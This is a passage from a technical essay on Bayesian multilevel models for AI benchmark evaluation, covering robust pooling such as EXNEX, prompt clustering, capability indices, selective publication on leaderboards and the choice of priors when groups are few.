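θⱼ ~ t(ν, μ, τ),

where a smaller ν gives heavier tails and a very large ν gives back the normal distribution. Under a normal distribution, the pull toward the mean keeps growing with distance. Under a t distribution, it weakens once a group is far enough away.

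Another repair is a mixture, in which each group may or may not belong to the shared population. Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2015), in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata*, proposed the exchangeable–nonexchangeable model, or EXNEX, for cancer trials that test one drug on several groups of patients. For each group j,

θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²) with probability π,

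θⱼ ~ Normal(mⱼ, vⱼ²) with probability 1 − π.

The first line is ordinary partial pooling. In the second, the analyst fixes mⱼ and vⱼ in advance, usually with a large vⱼ, so the group's estimate depends almost entirely on its own data. The results update the probability that each group belongs to the shared population.

The table shows these repairs applied to the ten families. Every row except the first treats the ordinary families' mean of 0.50 and spread of 0.05 as known. The nonexchangeable part of EXNEX is centred on 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.30.

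| Distribution of true rates | Family that scored 0.60 | Family that scored 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| One normal, fitted to all ten families | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| One normal, fitted to the nine ordinary families | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Student's t, ν = 4 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| EXNEX, π = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| EXNEX, π = 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.87 |

Both repairs pool the ordinary families strongly but shift the outlier's estimate only slightly. When data are scarce, however, the outlier's estimate depends on how common the analyst expects unusual families to be, because a few questions can't distinguish an unusual family from a lucky one. If the tenth family had passed 9 of only 10 questions, the t distribution would give 0.57, while EXNEX would give 0.76 with π = 0.5 and 0.63 with π = 0.9.

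### What the mixture costs in cancer trials

Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023) measured these drawbacks in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, using simulated trials with five groups of 13 patients. The drug was ineffective in a group if 15% of patients responded and effective if 45% did. They set each method's threshold so that 10% of groups would give a false positive if the drug worked in no group.

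When the drug worked in one group, the false-positive rate in the other four rose to 16.9% under the ordinary multilevel model and 11.8% under EXNEX. When it worked in two to four groups, the ordinary model's rate was between 21.6% and 42.1%. EXNEX's rate reached 16.1% when the drug worked in four of the five groups. In that case, the one ineffective group looks like an effective group that had poor results by chance, and 13 patients are too few to tell the difference.

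Another simulation drew each group's true response rate at random from either 0–15% or 35–50%, so the groups tended to form two clusters.

| Method | False positives | Real effects found | Trials with all five groups right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate analyses | 2.3% | 81.5% | 57.6% |
| Ordinary multilevel model | 5.0% | 87.5% | 63.1% |
| EXNEX | 3.2% | 86.0% | 63.6% |

EXNEX kept most of the gain from pooling and avoided most of the extra false positives. For an AI evaluator, a false positive might mean declaring a model safe on a task family where it isn't, because the model did well on other families.

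Analysts often fix π at 0.5, but Daniells and colleagues found that this responds too little to the data. In the example above, a family with an ordinary score of 0.60 gets only a 66% probability of being exchangeable. Their method instead sets each group's π according to how closely its results resemble those of the other groups. In scenarios where the drug worked in one to four groups, the stricter setting of this method kept the false positive rate at or below 11.2%. But when the drug worked in every group, that setting detected 89.8% of the effects, compared with 92.2% for EXNEX and 88.0% for separate analyses.

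Giving each group's π its own prior helps little, because each group has only one membership to learn from. If the priors are independent, only their averages matter. *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose‐Finding Trials* instead uses a common π for several drug compounds, so the data on all of them help estimate it. Groups can also be exchangeable in only one respect. *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* lets a patient group share information about a drug's toxicity but not about its efficacy. An evaluator could similarly pool an AI model with others on coding but not on image tasks.

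### Clusters learned from prompts

A mixture finds unusual groups from their scores, but an analyst can also look for hidden groups among the questions by comparing their text. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and cluster prompts with nearby embeddings. Their statistical model treats the number of clusters as unknown and averages over the plausible values.

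They tested it on four sets of attack prompts and two small language models, running every prompt 25 times. Clustering reduced the average error in predicting held-out results by 4–73%. Treating the prompts as independent had overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. On one set of attacks, the estimated success rate against the model Mamba-2.8B fell from 0.31 to about 0.26 with clustering, and to 0.20 when the clusters were based on human labels.

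The method gives all prompts in a cluster the same success rate (complete pooling) and estimates each cluster separately (no pooling). Two prompts with nearly the same wording can differ greatly in difficulty, and a shared rate hides that. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest letting rates vary within a cluster as an extension. The overall rate is an average over the clusters found in the benchmark, so its interval (0.24 to 0.28 in the Mamba example) doesn't include uncertainty about other kinds of attack. The average also weights clusters equally, which is sensible if a cluster is large only because someone wrote many variants of one attack, but not if that attack really is more common.

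### Public and private tasks

About 15% of the tasks in METR's time-horizon suite are public, and a model trained on those tasks could score higher on them than its ability warrants. Public and private tasks would then be two populations for that model but remain exchangeable for other models.

METR checked this by recalculating the horizons with private tasks only. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by no more than 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. With a common slope and a rough correction for noisy task lengths, it still fell from 7 hours 51 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes, so the model's shallow individual slope doesn't explain the drop.

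Almost the whole difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time. These are optimisation tasks, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at others too. METR suspects that the result mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can matter. Its confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, so the choice of tasks alone could plausibly produce a 40% change. METR did not conclude that Opus 4.6 had trained on the tasks. Anthropic said it had not, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation.

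An outsider can't verify Anthropic's statement, and simple checks may miss subtler effects of training. Comparing public and private tasks can't show whether contamination explains Opus 4.6's results either, because all five RE-Bench tasks are public and removing the public tasks removes the whole suite. In a multilevel model, a term for Opus 4.6 on public tasks would be hard to distinguish from a term for Opus 4.6 on RE-Bench, since both would account for nearly the same results. New private tasks of the same type would separate the two. If Opus 4.6 did equally well on those tasks, contamination would be an unlikely explanation.

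### Is one capability enough?

A similar question arises for whole benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI combines dozens of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each AI model one number. In the formula from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

1/(1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. Apart from noise, this assumes that two models with the same C would get the same score on every benchmark.

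*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and acknowledged that one number can't fully capture capability. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which includes images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The prediction errors therefore depend partly on which company developed the model.

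Two analyses from August 2026 tested whether one number is enough to describe a model's capability. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed a leaderboard with 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, four of them about paid work or tool use. A standard test for the number of underlying factors supported only one. When Zhu extracted three anyway, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance.

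Zhu then hid one work-related benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A single average explained 77.1% of the variance, and three factors explained 80.8%. The improvement is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero, and it appeared on most of the other benchmarks too. The single average did better than the three factors with prediction methods based on decision trees, but those methods fitted worse overall.

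The two results are compatible. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, so a second factor had to be fairly strong to pass the first test, but even a weak one could improve predictions. Zhu limits the claims to those 96, which are mostly leading models. A wider range of models would probably differ more in general ability, so one index would explain even more of the variation in their scores.

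*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, found a much larger advantage for modeling several skills. Its four-skill model beat a single index by about 1,000 points on a cross-validation measure, with an uncertainty of about 33. But its data include human test-takers, many of whom find visual puzzles easy and science questions very hard, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. Some of the improvement may therefore come from separating people from AI models.

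One index is good enough to rank AI models roughly but not to predict how a specialised model will do on a particular benchmark. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* provides separate indices for fields including cybersecurity, but splitting the data leaves less for each estimate. In the four-skill analysis, only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores from which to estimate four abilities.

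### When can missing scores be ignored?

Models at the same overall level specialise in different things, so it matters which benchmarks each one was tested on, and a missing score can hide a weakness.

An analyst can ignore why a score is missing if, given the observed scores and the predictors in the statistical model, the chance that it's missing doesn't depend on its value. Statisticians call such data missing at random, a confusing name because the gaps can follow a strong pattern. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a commenter from Epoch explains that the organisation gives priority to leading models, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier. These gaps do little harm if Epoch's choice of models depends on their size, release date or published results and the analysis accounts for those factors.

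Academic studies have a similar gap. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that the median paper tests models 10.45 index points behind the best one available at the time, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. An average over these papers would underestimate current AI, but an analyst can adjust for the difference because the papers name their models. The settings are harder to recover because only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models report whether reasoning was switched on.

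An analysis can't ignore missing scores when someone saw the results before deciding which to publish. Suppose a developer tests a model on ten equally hard benchmarks, and the model's true scores vary between them with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the developer publishes only the best five, the published average is about 7.4 points too high. Larger benchmarks wouldn't remove this bias, because they would only measure the same five scores more precisely.

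Shrinkage does little to correct this bias. If AI models' general levels also have a standard deviation of 10 points, an analyst who treats the five scores as a random sample gives their average a weight of 100/(100 + 100/5) = 0.83. For a model whose true level is average, the estimate is still 6.2 points too high. A second developer that chose five benchmarks in advance and got the same scores would receive the same estimate, because the formula does not depend on how the scores were chosen. If every developer selected its results in this way, the common mean would also be too high.

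### The best of 27 variants

A developer can also select among models instead of benchmarks. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers, a developer could test many variants privately and publish only the score of the one it released. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

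The winner may have scored highest because it is better than the other variants or because it had luckier votes. To isolate luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two confidence intervals overlap. They do, since the 17-point gap is only slightly more than one standard error of the difference. But a developer that picks the higher score benefits from this noise, so the objection doesn't answer the criticism.

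The benefit depends on how noisy the scores are. Each copy's score had a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would on average score two standard errors, or 22 points, too high. In LMArena's simulation, the gain was only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which implies a standard error of about 5 points for each score.

Singh and colleagues' simulation gave larger gains, of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena points out in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, and that real differences between variants are not an error. LMArena's estimate is the better guide to the gain from luck alone. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the study's authors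 work at Cohere, which competes on it.

New votes collected after a model is selected reduce the error that luck added to its score. If a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes on the released model would reduce the error to about 5.5 points. LMArena announced that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Discarding the votes from before the selection would remove this error immediately but would make the score noisier.

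Collecting new votes doesn't remove an advantage that is specific to the leaderboard. Suppose variants' general abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points, and their separate advantages with Arena voters have one of 20. The variant with the highest true Arena score out of 27 would then be about 45 points above the average variant, but only 9 of those points would reflect general ability. A published score chosen this way therefore overstates how much better the model will be elsewhere. LMArena argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model, which is a good defence of private testing but doesn't remove the overstatement. Willison, a software developer, adds that hiding the other variants' scores deprives the public of information about how well a company builds models.

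### Why partial pooling misses the selection

Partial pooling can, in principle, correct for selecting the highest-scoring variant. If the analyst knew the distribution of all the variants' true values, the random-intercept formula would give the right estimate even for that variant. For 27 identical copies, τ between variants would be zero, and the formula would pull the published score all the way to their common mean.

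But a leaderboard contains only the winners. A τ estimated from it measures the differences between published models from many developers, which are much larger than those between copies of one model. If that τ were 50 points, a score with a standard error of 11 would get a weight of 0.95, and pooling would shrink the 22 points of luck only to 21.

The simplest fix is to publish every variant's score, as Singh and colleagues recommend. An analyst could then nest the variants within their developer and estimate how much they really differ. The drawback is that developers would have to reveal failed experiments.

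### The best score across settings

The Epoch Capabilities Index openly selects scores, taking a model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort to capture the upper end of the model's capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. That is a legitimate thing to measure, and the higher score is not an error if more effort really improves the results.

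However, some of the difference between settings is luck. If a model's true rate on a test of 198 questions is 60% at each of four settings, the highest of four independent scores will be about 3.6 points too high on average. A model tested at only one setting doesn't get this upward bias. The best setting can also differ between benchmarks, so the index may reflect a set of scores that no single setting could produce.

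An evaluator can remove the luck by choosing the setting on half of the questions and reporting the score on the other half, but this makes the reported score noisier. The four-skill analysis instead treats each effort setting as a separate test-taker, tied to the same release. This keeps all the scores but leaves fewer for each test-taker.

The index also draws on developers' own reports for 14 of its 59 benchmarks, mostly older ones. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers may cherry-pick these scores. To limit the bias, Epoch runs some benchmarks itself and collects others from independent leaderboards, which report results whether or not they are favorable. Scores can also differ between sources for reasons other than cherry-picking. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, the developer reported 65% and Epoch AI got 55% over 16 runs, a difference Epoch attributed to evaluation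 settings.

The index also excludes models with fewer than four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, since scores near 0 or 1 provide little information about capability. This avoids very uncertain estimates, but it can leave out weak models that fail nearly everything. The average of the listed models is therefore not an average of all models tested.

### Modelling the selection

When the hidden scores are unavailable, an analyst can include the selection in the statistical model. Suppose a developer publishes a score only if it is above c. The probability density of a published score y is then

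φ((y − θ)/s) / (s × [1 − Φ((c − θ)/s)]),

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The denominator includes the probability that a score from a model with true value θ would be published. A low θ makes publication unlikely, but it also makes any score that does get published likely to be just above the threshold.

For a published score of 0.72 with a standard error of 0.05, the best estimate is 0.61 if the threshold is 0.70 and 0.71 if it is 0.65. Outsiders rarely know the threshold, and they can't tell from a single published score which of the two is right. Such models are therefore most useful for showing how much a conclusion depends on the assumed selection.

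Independent tests give a firmer basis. If several models have both a developer's score and an independent score on the same benchmarks, the analyst can estimate the average difference and subtract it from other developer-reported scores. This assumes that the unchecked scores are inflated by a similar amount. They could be inflated more if developers select results more freely where nobody else tests.

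### What predictive checks can find

A posterior predictive check tests whether a fitted model could have produced the data. The analyst draws parameter values from the posterior distribution, simulates new scores from them, and compares some feature of the simulated scores with the real ones. The check can miss a poor fit if the analyst compares the wrong feature. When the scores of ten 40-question families cluster at 0.30 and 0.80, a normal model reproduces their mean and standard deviation almost perfectly. But it would put about three scores between 0.45 and 0.65, where the real data usually have none.

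This check can miss an outlier because the outlier itself inflates τ. With the normal distribution fitted to all ten families in the first example, about one simulated dataset in ten has a family that scores 0.90 or more, so the real outlier looks only mildly unusual. Leaving out one group works better. A model fitted to the other nine families gives the outlier about a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring that high. But if there are two such outliers, leaving out one still leaves the other to inflate τ, and the chance rises to about 1 in 90. A chance of 1 in 90 isn't alarming with 11 families to check, so an analyst who suspects several outliers should leave them out together.

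Models that predict scores well can also support different conclusions. In the four-skill analysis, six of the final model's ten runs settled on one solution and four on another, and both solutions fit the scores equally well. Human groups' estimated ability at agentic tasks was on average 2.7 units lower in the second solution, and forecasts of when AI will overtake them differed by a few months to years. A separate check showed that the model's prediction intervals were too wide, but it could not show which solution was right.

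Neither kind of check detects selective publication. If developers publish only their favourable results, a model fitted to some of those results will predict the others well, because the same selection affected both. To detect it, an evaluator needs scores that nobody selected, for example from running the benchmarks a developer left out of its report.

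## How few groups are too few?

Partial pooling requires a value for τ, the between-group standard deviation, and so does any prediction for an untested group. Each group has only one true score, so a benchmark with thousands of questions in three task families provides only three scores for estimating how much families differ.

### Questions cannot replace groups

Suppose an evaluator somehow knew the true values of k groups exactly, and let S be their sample standard deviation. If the values come from a normal distribution, the quantity

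(k − 1)S²/τ²

follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of k − 1 squared standard normal draws. With three groups, it lies between 0.0506 and 7.38 with 95% probability. Solving for τ gives a range from √(2/7.38) = 0.52 to √(2/0.0506) = 6.3 times S.

| Groups | 95% range for τ, as a multiple of S | Weight on a further group's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 | 0.17 to 1.00 |
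| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.21 to 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.26 to 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 0.32 to 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.46 | 0.37 to 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.84 to 1.25 | 0.41 to 0.61 |

The last column is for one more group, measured with a standard error of S. Its score would get a weight of 0.5 if τ equaled S. With three groups, the data are consistent with anything from strong pooling to almost none.

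These ranges are the best case, because real scores also contain sampling error. Adding questions removes that error but can't make the ranges narrower than these. In the next table, the estimate of τ is about 0.10 in every row, and only the design changes.

| Design | Total questions | 95% range for τ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 families of 50 questions | 250 | 0.02 to 0.34 |
| 5 families of 5,000 questions | 25,000 | 0.06 to 0.28 |
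| 20 families of 50 questions | 1,000 | 0.06 to 0.16 |

A thousand questions in 20 families give a better estimate of τ than 25,000 questions in five.

Real data show the same pattern. Hardy and colleagues fitted a model to nine agent benchmarks and estimated, from the same runs, a standard deviation in log-odds of 2.45 between benchmarks and 2.41 between tasks within a benchmark. The between-benchmark estimate has a 95% interval from 1.39 to 4.21 because there are only nine benchmarks. The between-task estimate is based on 1,117 tasks, and its interval runs only from 2.25 to 2.58.

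### Estimates of exactly zero

Much software estimates τ by maximum likelihood, which picks the values of μ and τ that make the observed scores most probable. The resulting estimate of τ tends to be too small because the method doesn't account for error in the estimated mean. Restricted maximum likelihood corrects for this. When all groups have the same standard error s, its estimate of τ² is the variance of the scores minus s², or zero if that difference is negative.

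With few groups, estimates of τ are often zero even when the true τ is not. Suppose τ equals s, so that the right weight on a group's own score is 0.5. With three groups, restricted maximum likelihood estimates τ as zero 39% of the time, and ordinary maximum likelihood does so 53% of the time. With five groups, the figures are 26% and 36%, and with 20 they are about 4% and 5%.

With an estimate of zero, an evaluator who asked for partial pooling gets complete pooling by accident.

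A full Bayesian analysis avoids this. For analysts who want a single best value, Gelman recommends priors that are zero at τ = 0. His 2018 blog post *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* explains that a gamma prior with shape 2 keeps the most probable value of τ above zero but lets it come as close to zero as the data support.

### Why a flat prior fails

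Gelman (2006) shows in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* that a flat prior on τ gives an improper posterior when there are only one or two groups. The total probability of an improper posterior is infinite, so it can't be used to calculate probabilities. A flat prior treats all positive values as equally likely, which makes it the obvious choice for someone who knows nothing about τ.

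The reason is how slowly the likelihood falls as τ grows. The scores of k groups have k − 1 independent differences. When τ is very large, each difference makes the observed scores less probable by a factor of about τ, so the likelihood falls as 1/τᵏ⁻¹. With two groups, this is 1/τ, and the area under that curve is infinite. The result is, in effect, an infinite τ and no shrinkage. With three groups, the curve is 1/τ² and the area is finite, but the posterior mean of τ is still infinite.

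Even when the posterior exists, a flat prior favours large values of τ. If an evaluator knew three true values exactly, the 95% posterior range for τ would run from 0.63 to 45 times S. With five, it would run from 0.65 to 4.3 times S. Gelman warns that with four or five groups, estimates of τ will tend to be too high, so the model will shrink scores too little.

Making the prior flat on another scale doesn't help. A prior flat on τ² favours large values even more and needs at least four groups. A prior flat on the logarithm of τ fails for any number of groups, because it puts infinite weight near zero and the data can never rule out a τ of zero.

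### Gelman's schools

For many years, the usual prior for the variance τ² was an inverse-gamma distribution with both parameters set to a small number such as 0.001. It made computation convenient and was supposed to carry almost no information. Gelman tested it on Rubin's eight coaching experiments.

With a flat prior on τ, the data supported values from zero to about 20 points, with a thin tail beyond. An inverse-gamma prior with both parameters set to 1 kept τ mostly between 0.5 and 5 points, and setting them to 0.001 pushed τ even closer to zero. Under both inverse-gamma priors, the posterior mostly reflected the prior, and the school estimates shrank more as a result.

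Gelman then kept only the first three schools. Under the flat prior, the posterior for τ had an extremely long tail, reaching far above 100 points, which he considered a realistic maximum. He replaced the flat prior with a half-Cauchy prior, the positive half of a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, and set its scale to 25 points, slightly more than he expected τ to be. This removed most of the unrealistic values and hardly changed the lower end of the posterior.

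Gelman (2006) advised starting with a flat prior on τ when there are five or more groups, and using a half-Cauchy or similar prior with a high but still believable scale when there are fewer. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, also argued that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default when an analysis needs a proper prior.

The half-Cauchy still allows some strange values. With a scale of 25 points, it gives a 16% chance that τ is above 100. On the log-odds scale, a half-Cauchy with scale 1 gives a 13% chance that τ is above 5. If τ is 5 and the average pass rate is 50%, groups one standard deviation below and above average have pass rates of 0.7% and 99.3%. According to Gelman's blog, by 2018 he and his colleagues preferred a half-normal prior with scale 1, which is the positive half of a bell curve and puts 95% of its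 probability on values below 2.

### Do likelihood methods fail with few countries?

Political scientists have the same problem when they compare survey data from a few countries. They usually want to know how a feature of a country, such as its electoral system, affects the people who live there.

Stegmueller (2013), in *How Many Countries for Multilevel Modeling?*, used a large simulation to compare maximum likelihood with Bayesian methods. He concluded that with few countries, maximum likelihood can give severely biased estimates and intervals that are much too narrow, especially when the model lets the effect of an individual's characteristics depend on the country's. He recommended the Bayesian methods because they were more robust and gave more cautious tests.

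Elff, Heisig and colleagues, in *No Need to Turn Bayesian in Multilevel Analysis with Few Clusters*, reject both the finding of bias and the recommendation. They prove that maximum likelihood estimates of the coefficients are unbiased even with few countries, and attribute the apparent bias to random error in the simulation and flaws in its design. They accept that the usual intervals are too narrow, and correct this by using restricted maximum likelihood and a t-distribution.

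Elff and colleagues have the better argument about bias, at least for linear models. If every random error in a dataset changed sign, the variance estimates would stay the same, because they depend only on the sizes of the deviations, but the error in each coefficient would change sign. If the random errors are symmetric, the original and flipped datasets are equally likely, so the errors in each coefficient cancel out on average. This argument doesn't apply exactly to pass-or-fail models in log-odds.

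We can easily calculate how much the intervals matter in the simplest case, an average over k equally well-measured groups, if we exclude datasets where τ is estimated to be zero.

| Groups | Maximum likelihood, ±1.96 standard errors | Restricted, ±1.96 standard errors | Multiplier that gives 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 81% | 4.30 |
| 5 | 85% | 88% | 2.78 |
| 20 | 93% | 93% | 2.09 |

The middle columns show how often a nominal 95% interval contains the true average. The last column gives the multiplier to use with restricted maximum likelihood, taken from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. In the earlier example of 40 models from five developers, the standard error of the average was 3.4 points when used to estimate the average for developers in general. The interval should therefore extend 9.4 points in each direction, not 6.7.

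Group-level predictors also use up degrees of freedom. An evaluator with data from five developers might include each developer's average compute and whether it publishes its weights. Estimating the overall mean and these two coefficients leaves two degrees of freedom for estimating the variation between developers, the same as with three groups and no predictors.

Both sides therefore advise against using maximum likelihood with the usual critical value of 1.96. Their disagreement is about coefficients, but AI evaluators mostly want estimates for the groups themselves. For that purpose, restricted maximum likelihood still estimates τ as zero too often, and a Bayesian analysis still depends on its prior. Advice in the social sciences on the minimum number of countries ranges from 15 to 50, partly because some quantities take far more groups to estimate than others.

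### Two domains and a narrow prior

The first worked example from Luettgau and colleagues has two groups, the fewest that can differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.47 on coding and 0.84 on reasoning, a gap of about 1.8 in log-odds. The standard deviation between domains has a half-normal prior with scale 0.1, the same narrow prior as in their comparison of two AI models. A gap of 1.8 is nearly impossible under this prior, although Luettgau and colleagues call their priors "mildly informative".

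The posterior for τ then lies between about 0.25 and 0.45. This is above nearly all the values the prior allowed, but below the range of 0.56 to 40 that the two domains imply by themselves.

The scores for the two domains, and the difference between them, hardly depend on the prior, because thousands of answers give each domain's own data a weight of at least 0.97. The prior does affect any statement about domains in general, as the next table shows. The table's ranges are calculated with τ fixed at its most probable value under each prior and with no prior information about the mean, so they are approximate and somewhat too narrow.

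| Prior for τ | Most probable τ | 95% range for the average domain | 95% range for a third domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.57 to 0.78 | 0.48 to 0.83 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.44 to 0.85 | 0.28 to 0.92 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.92 | 0.37 to 0.89 | 0.19 to 0.95 |
| Half-t, 3 degrees of freedom, scale 2.5 | 1.12 | 0.31 to 0.91 | 0.13 to 0.97 |

With only two domains and no prior, the 95% interval for the average domain uses a t-distribution with one degree of freedom. Its multiplier is 12.7, so the interval covers nearly everything from 0 to 1. An evaluator can't predict from two domains how Claude would do on a third.

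The model also has a level above the domains, with its own standard deviation. Only one value, the domain mean, is drawn from the distribution at this level. A single value gives even less information about spread than two domains do, so the posterior for this standard deviation is almost entirely its prior.

The prior would also affect the domain scores if the benchmarks were small. If the same two scores came from 20 questions each, the prior with scale 0.1 would give estimates of about 0.62 for coding and 0.63 for reasoning, while the prior with scale 1 would give about 0.52 and 0.78.

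### Two or three scaffolds

Hardy and colleagues used the last prior in the table for all of their standard deviations. They call it "weakly informative", and its scale is 25 times as large as that of the prior Luettgau and colleagues chose. With few groups, the choice between two such priors can determine the result, even though both labels sound harmless.

Hardy and colleagues had data from only two or three scaffolds for each benchmark. They analysed each benchmark separately and estimated its inter-scaffold reliability, the expected correlation between AI models' levels under one scaffold and under another. The estimate for Online-Mind2Web is 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. At the lower limit, two scaffolds would agree on which of two models is better about half the time, as expected by chance. At the upper limit, they would agree about 70% of the time. For CORE-Bench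 Hard, which has three scaffolds, the estimate is 0.852, with an interval from 0.631 to 0.947.

Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks, so the wide interval isn't due to a shortage of questions.

The number of models that ran with both scaffolds matters as well as the number of scaffolds. Inter-scaffold reliability depends on how much each model gains or loses from a change of scaffold, and only models that ran with both provide direct evidence of that. Online-Mind2Web has 13 models and 23 pairs of model and scaffold, so ten models ran with both. The programming benchmark USACO also has 13 models but only 14 pairs, so just one model ran with both. USACO's estimate of inter-scaffold reliability therefore comes almost entirely from the prior and that one model.

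The number of scaffolds does matter for estimating the general difference between scaffolds, which raises or lowers all models together. Hardy and colleagues estimated this difference both by maximum likelihood and with their Bayesian model, and the two results conflict on three of the six benchmarks with two scaffolds.

| Benchmark | Scaffolds' share of variance, maximum likelihood | Scaffolds' share of variance, Bayesian |
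|---|---|---|
| USACO | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| AssistantBench | 0.000 | 0.181 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.000 | 0.085 |

The zeros are weak evidence that scaffolds make no difference, but the Bayesian figures are not good evidence of a difference either. They are posterior means, and with two groups, the long upper tail of the prior strongly influences the mean. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, for example, the posterior mean of the scaffold share is 0.27 and the median is 0.19.

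Hardy and colleagues suggest fitting such data with several methods. If the methods disagree about which sources of variation matter most, Hardy and colleagues conclude that the benchmark has too little data to answer that question. These three benchmarks have too little data to support a general claim about how much scaffolds matter.

### A prior that picks the winner

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) compares two simulated AI models on three tasks, with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Both models have a true accuracy of 0.50 on every task, except that model B has 0.525 on the first. On the first task, model A gets 100 of the 200 questions right and model B gets 115. On the other two, each model gets exactly half right.

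A bootstrap of the questions gives a 95% interval for A's average minus B's from −0.059 to 0.010. A beta-binomial multilevel model gives −0.021 to −0.003. Only the second interval excludes zero, and Longjohn and colleagues present this as an example of how prior information can lead to the correct conclusion.

However, the prior already contains that conclusion. It is centred on 2,000 successes and 2,000 failures per task for model A, and on 2,100 successes and 1,900 failures for model B. The analysis therefore starts as if each model had already answered 4,000 questions on each task, with B scoring 2.5 percentage points higher.

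If the two models swap priors, the same data give an interval from about 0.001 to 0.020 in favour of A, which is wrong. If both models get A's prior, the estimated difference is about 0.1 points and the interval easily includes zero. A prior that favours B could be reasonable if it came from earlier tests, but then those tests would be the main evidence.

The three tasks also have no influence on how strongly the model pools, because the prior fixes the number of imaginary questions at 4,000, give or take about 30. This implies a between-task standard deviation of 0.8 points whatever the results are.

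For their analysis of real image benchmarks, Longjohn and colleagues use a prior that looks much vaguer but, like the inverse-gamma prior, is very informative about τ. The numbers of imaginary successes and failures each have an exponential distribution with a mean of 10,000, to allow a wide range of values. But large numbers mean that the tasks are nearly identical, so the prior puts at least 97% of its probability on a between-task standard deviation below 1 percentage point. Data from many varied tasks would override it, but data from three similar tasks might not.

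### Five tasks and a new one

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial of AI help for novices in which 153 people attempted five tasks. It applies the pooled model both to those five tasks and to a hypothetical further task of the same kind.

For completing a sequence of three of the five tasks, the pooled model gives a success rate 1.32 times as high with AI help as without it (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). For a further task, the ratio is 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). Alternative models, including some with an independent effect for each task, gave similar pooled effects but different results for individual tasks.

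The analysts interpret the upper limit of 2.62 for a new task as probably ruling out larger effects. That limit depends on the standard deviation of AI help's benefit across tasks. With only five tasks, this standard deviation would be uncertain by a factor of almost five even if the benefit on each task were measured perfectly, and some were measured imprecisely because few participants completed those tasks. The pooled effect is therefore better supported than the limit for a new task.

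The cross-validation that favoured the pooled model doesn't resolve this, because other participants' results on the same task remained in the data each time. To test predictions for a new task, the analysts would have to leave out whole tasks, which they could do only five times.

### What an evaluator can do

The first step is to fit the model with several priors for τ, as in the table for the two domains, and publish the results side by side. Conclusions that hold under every plausible prior, such as Claude's lower score on coding, are safe to report. If a range changes with the prior from 0.48–0.83 to 0.13–0.97, the evaluator should say that the data don't determine the range.

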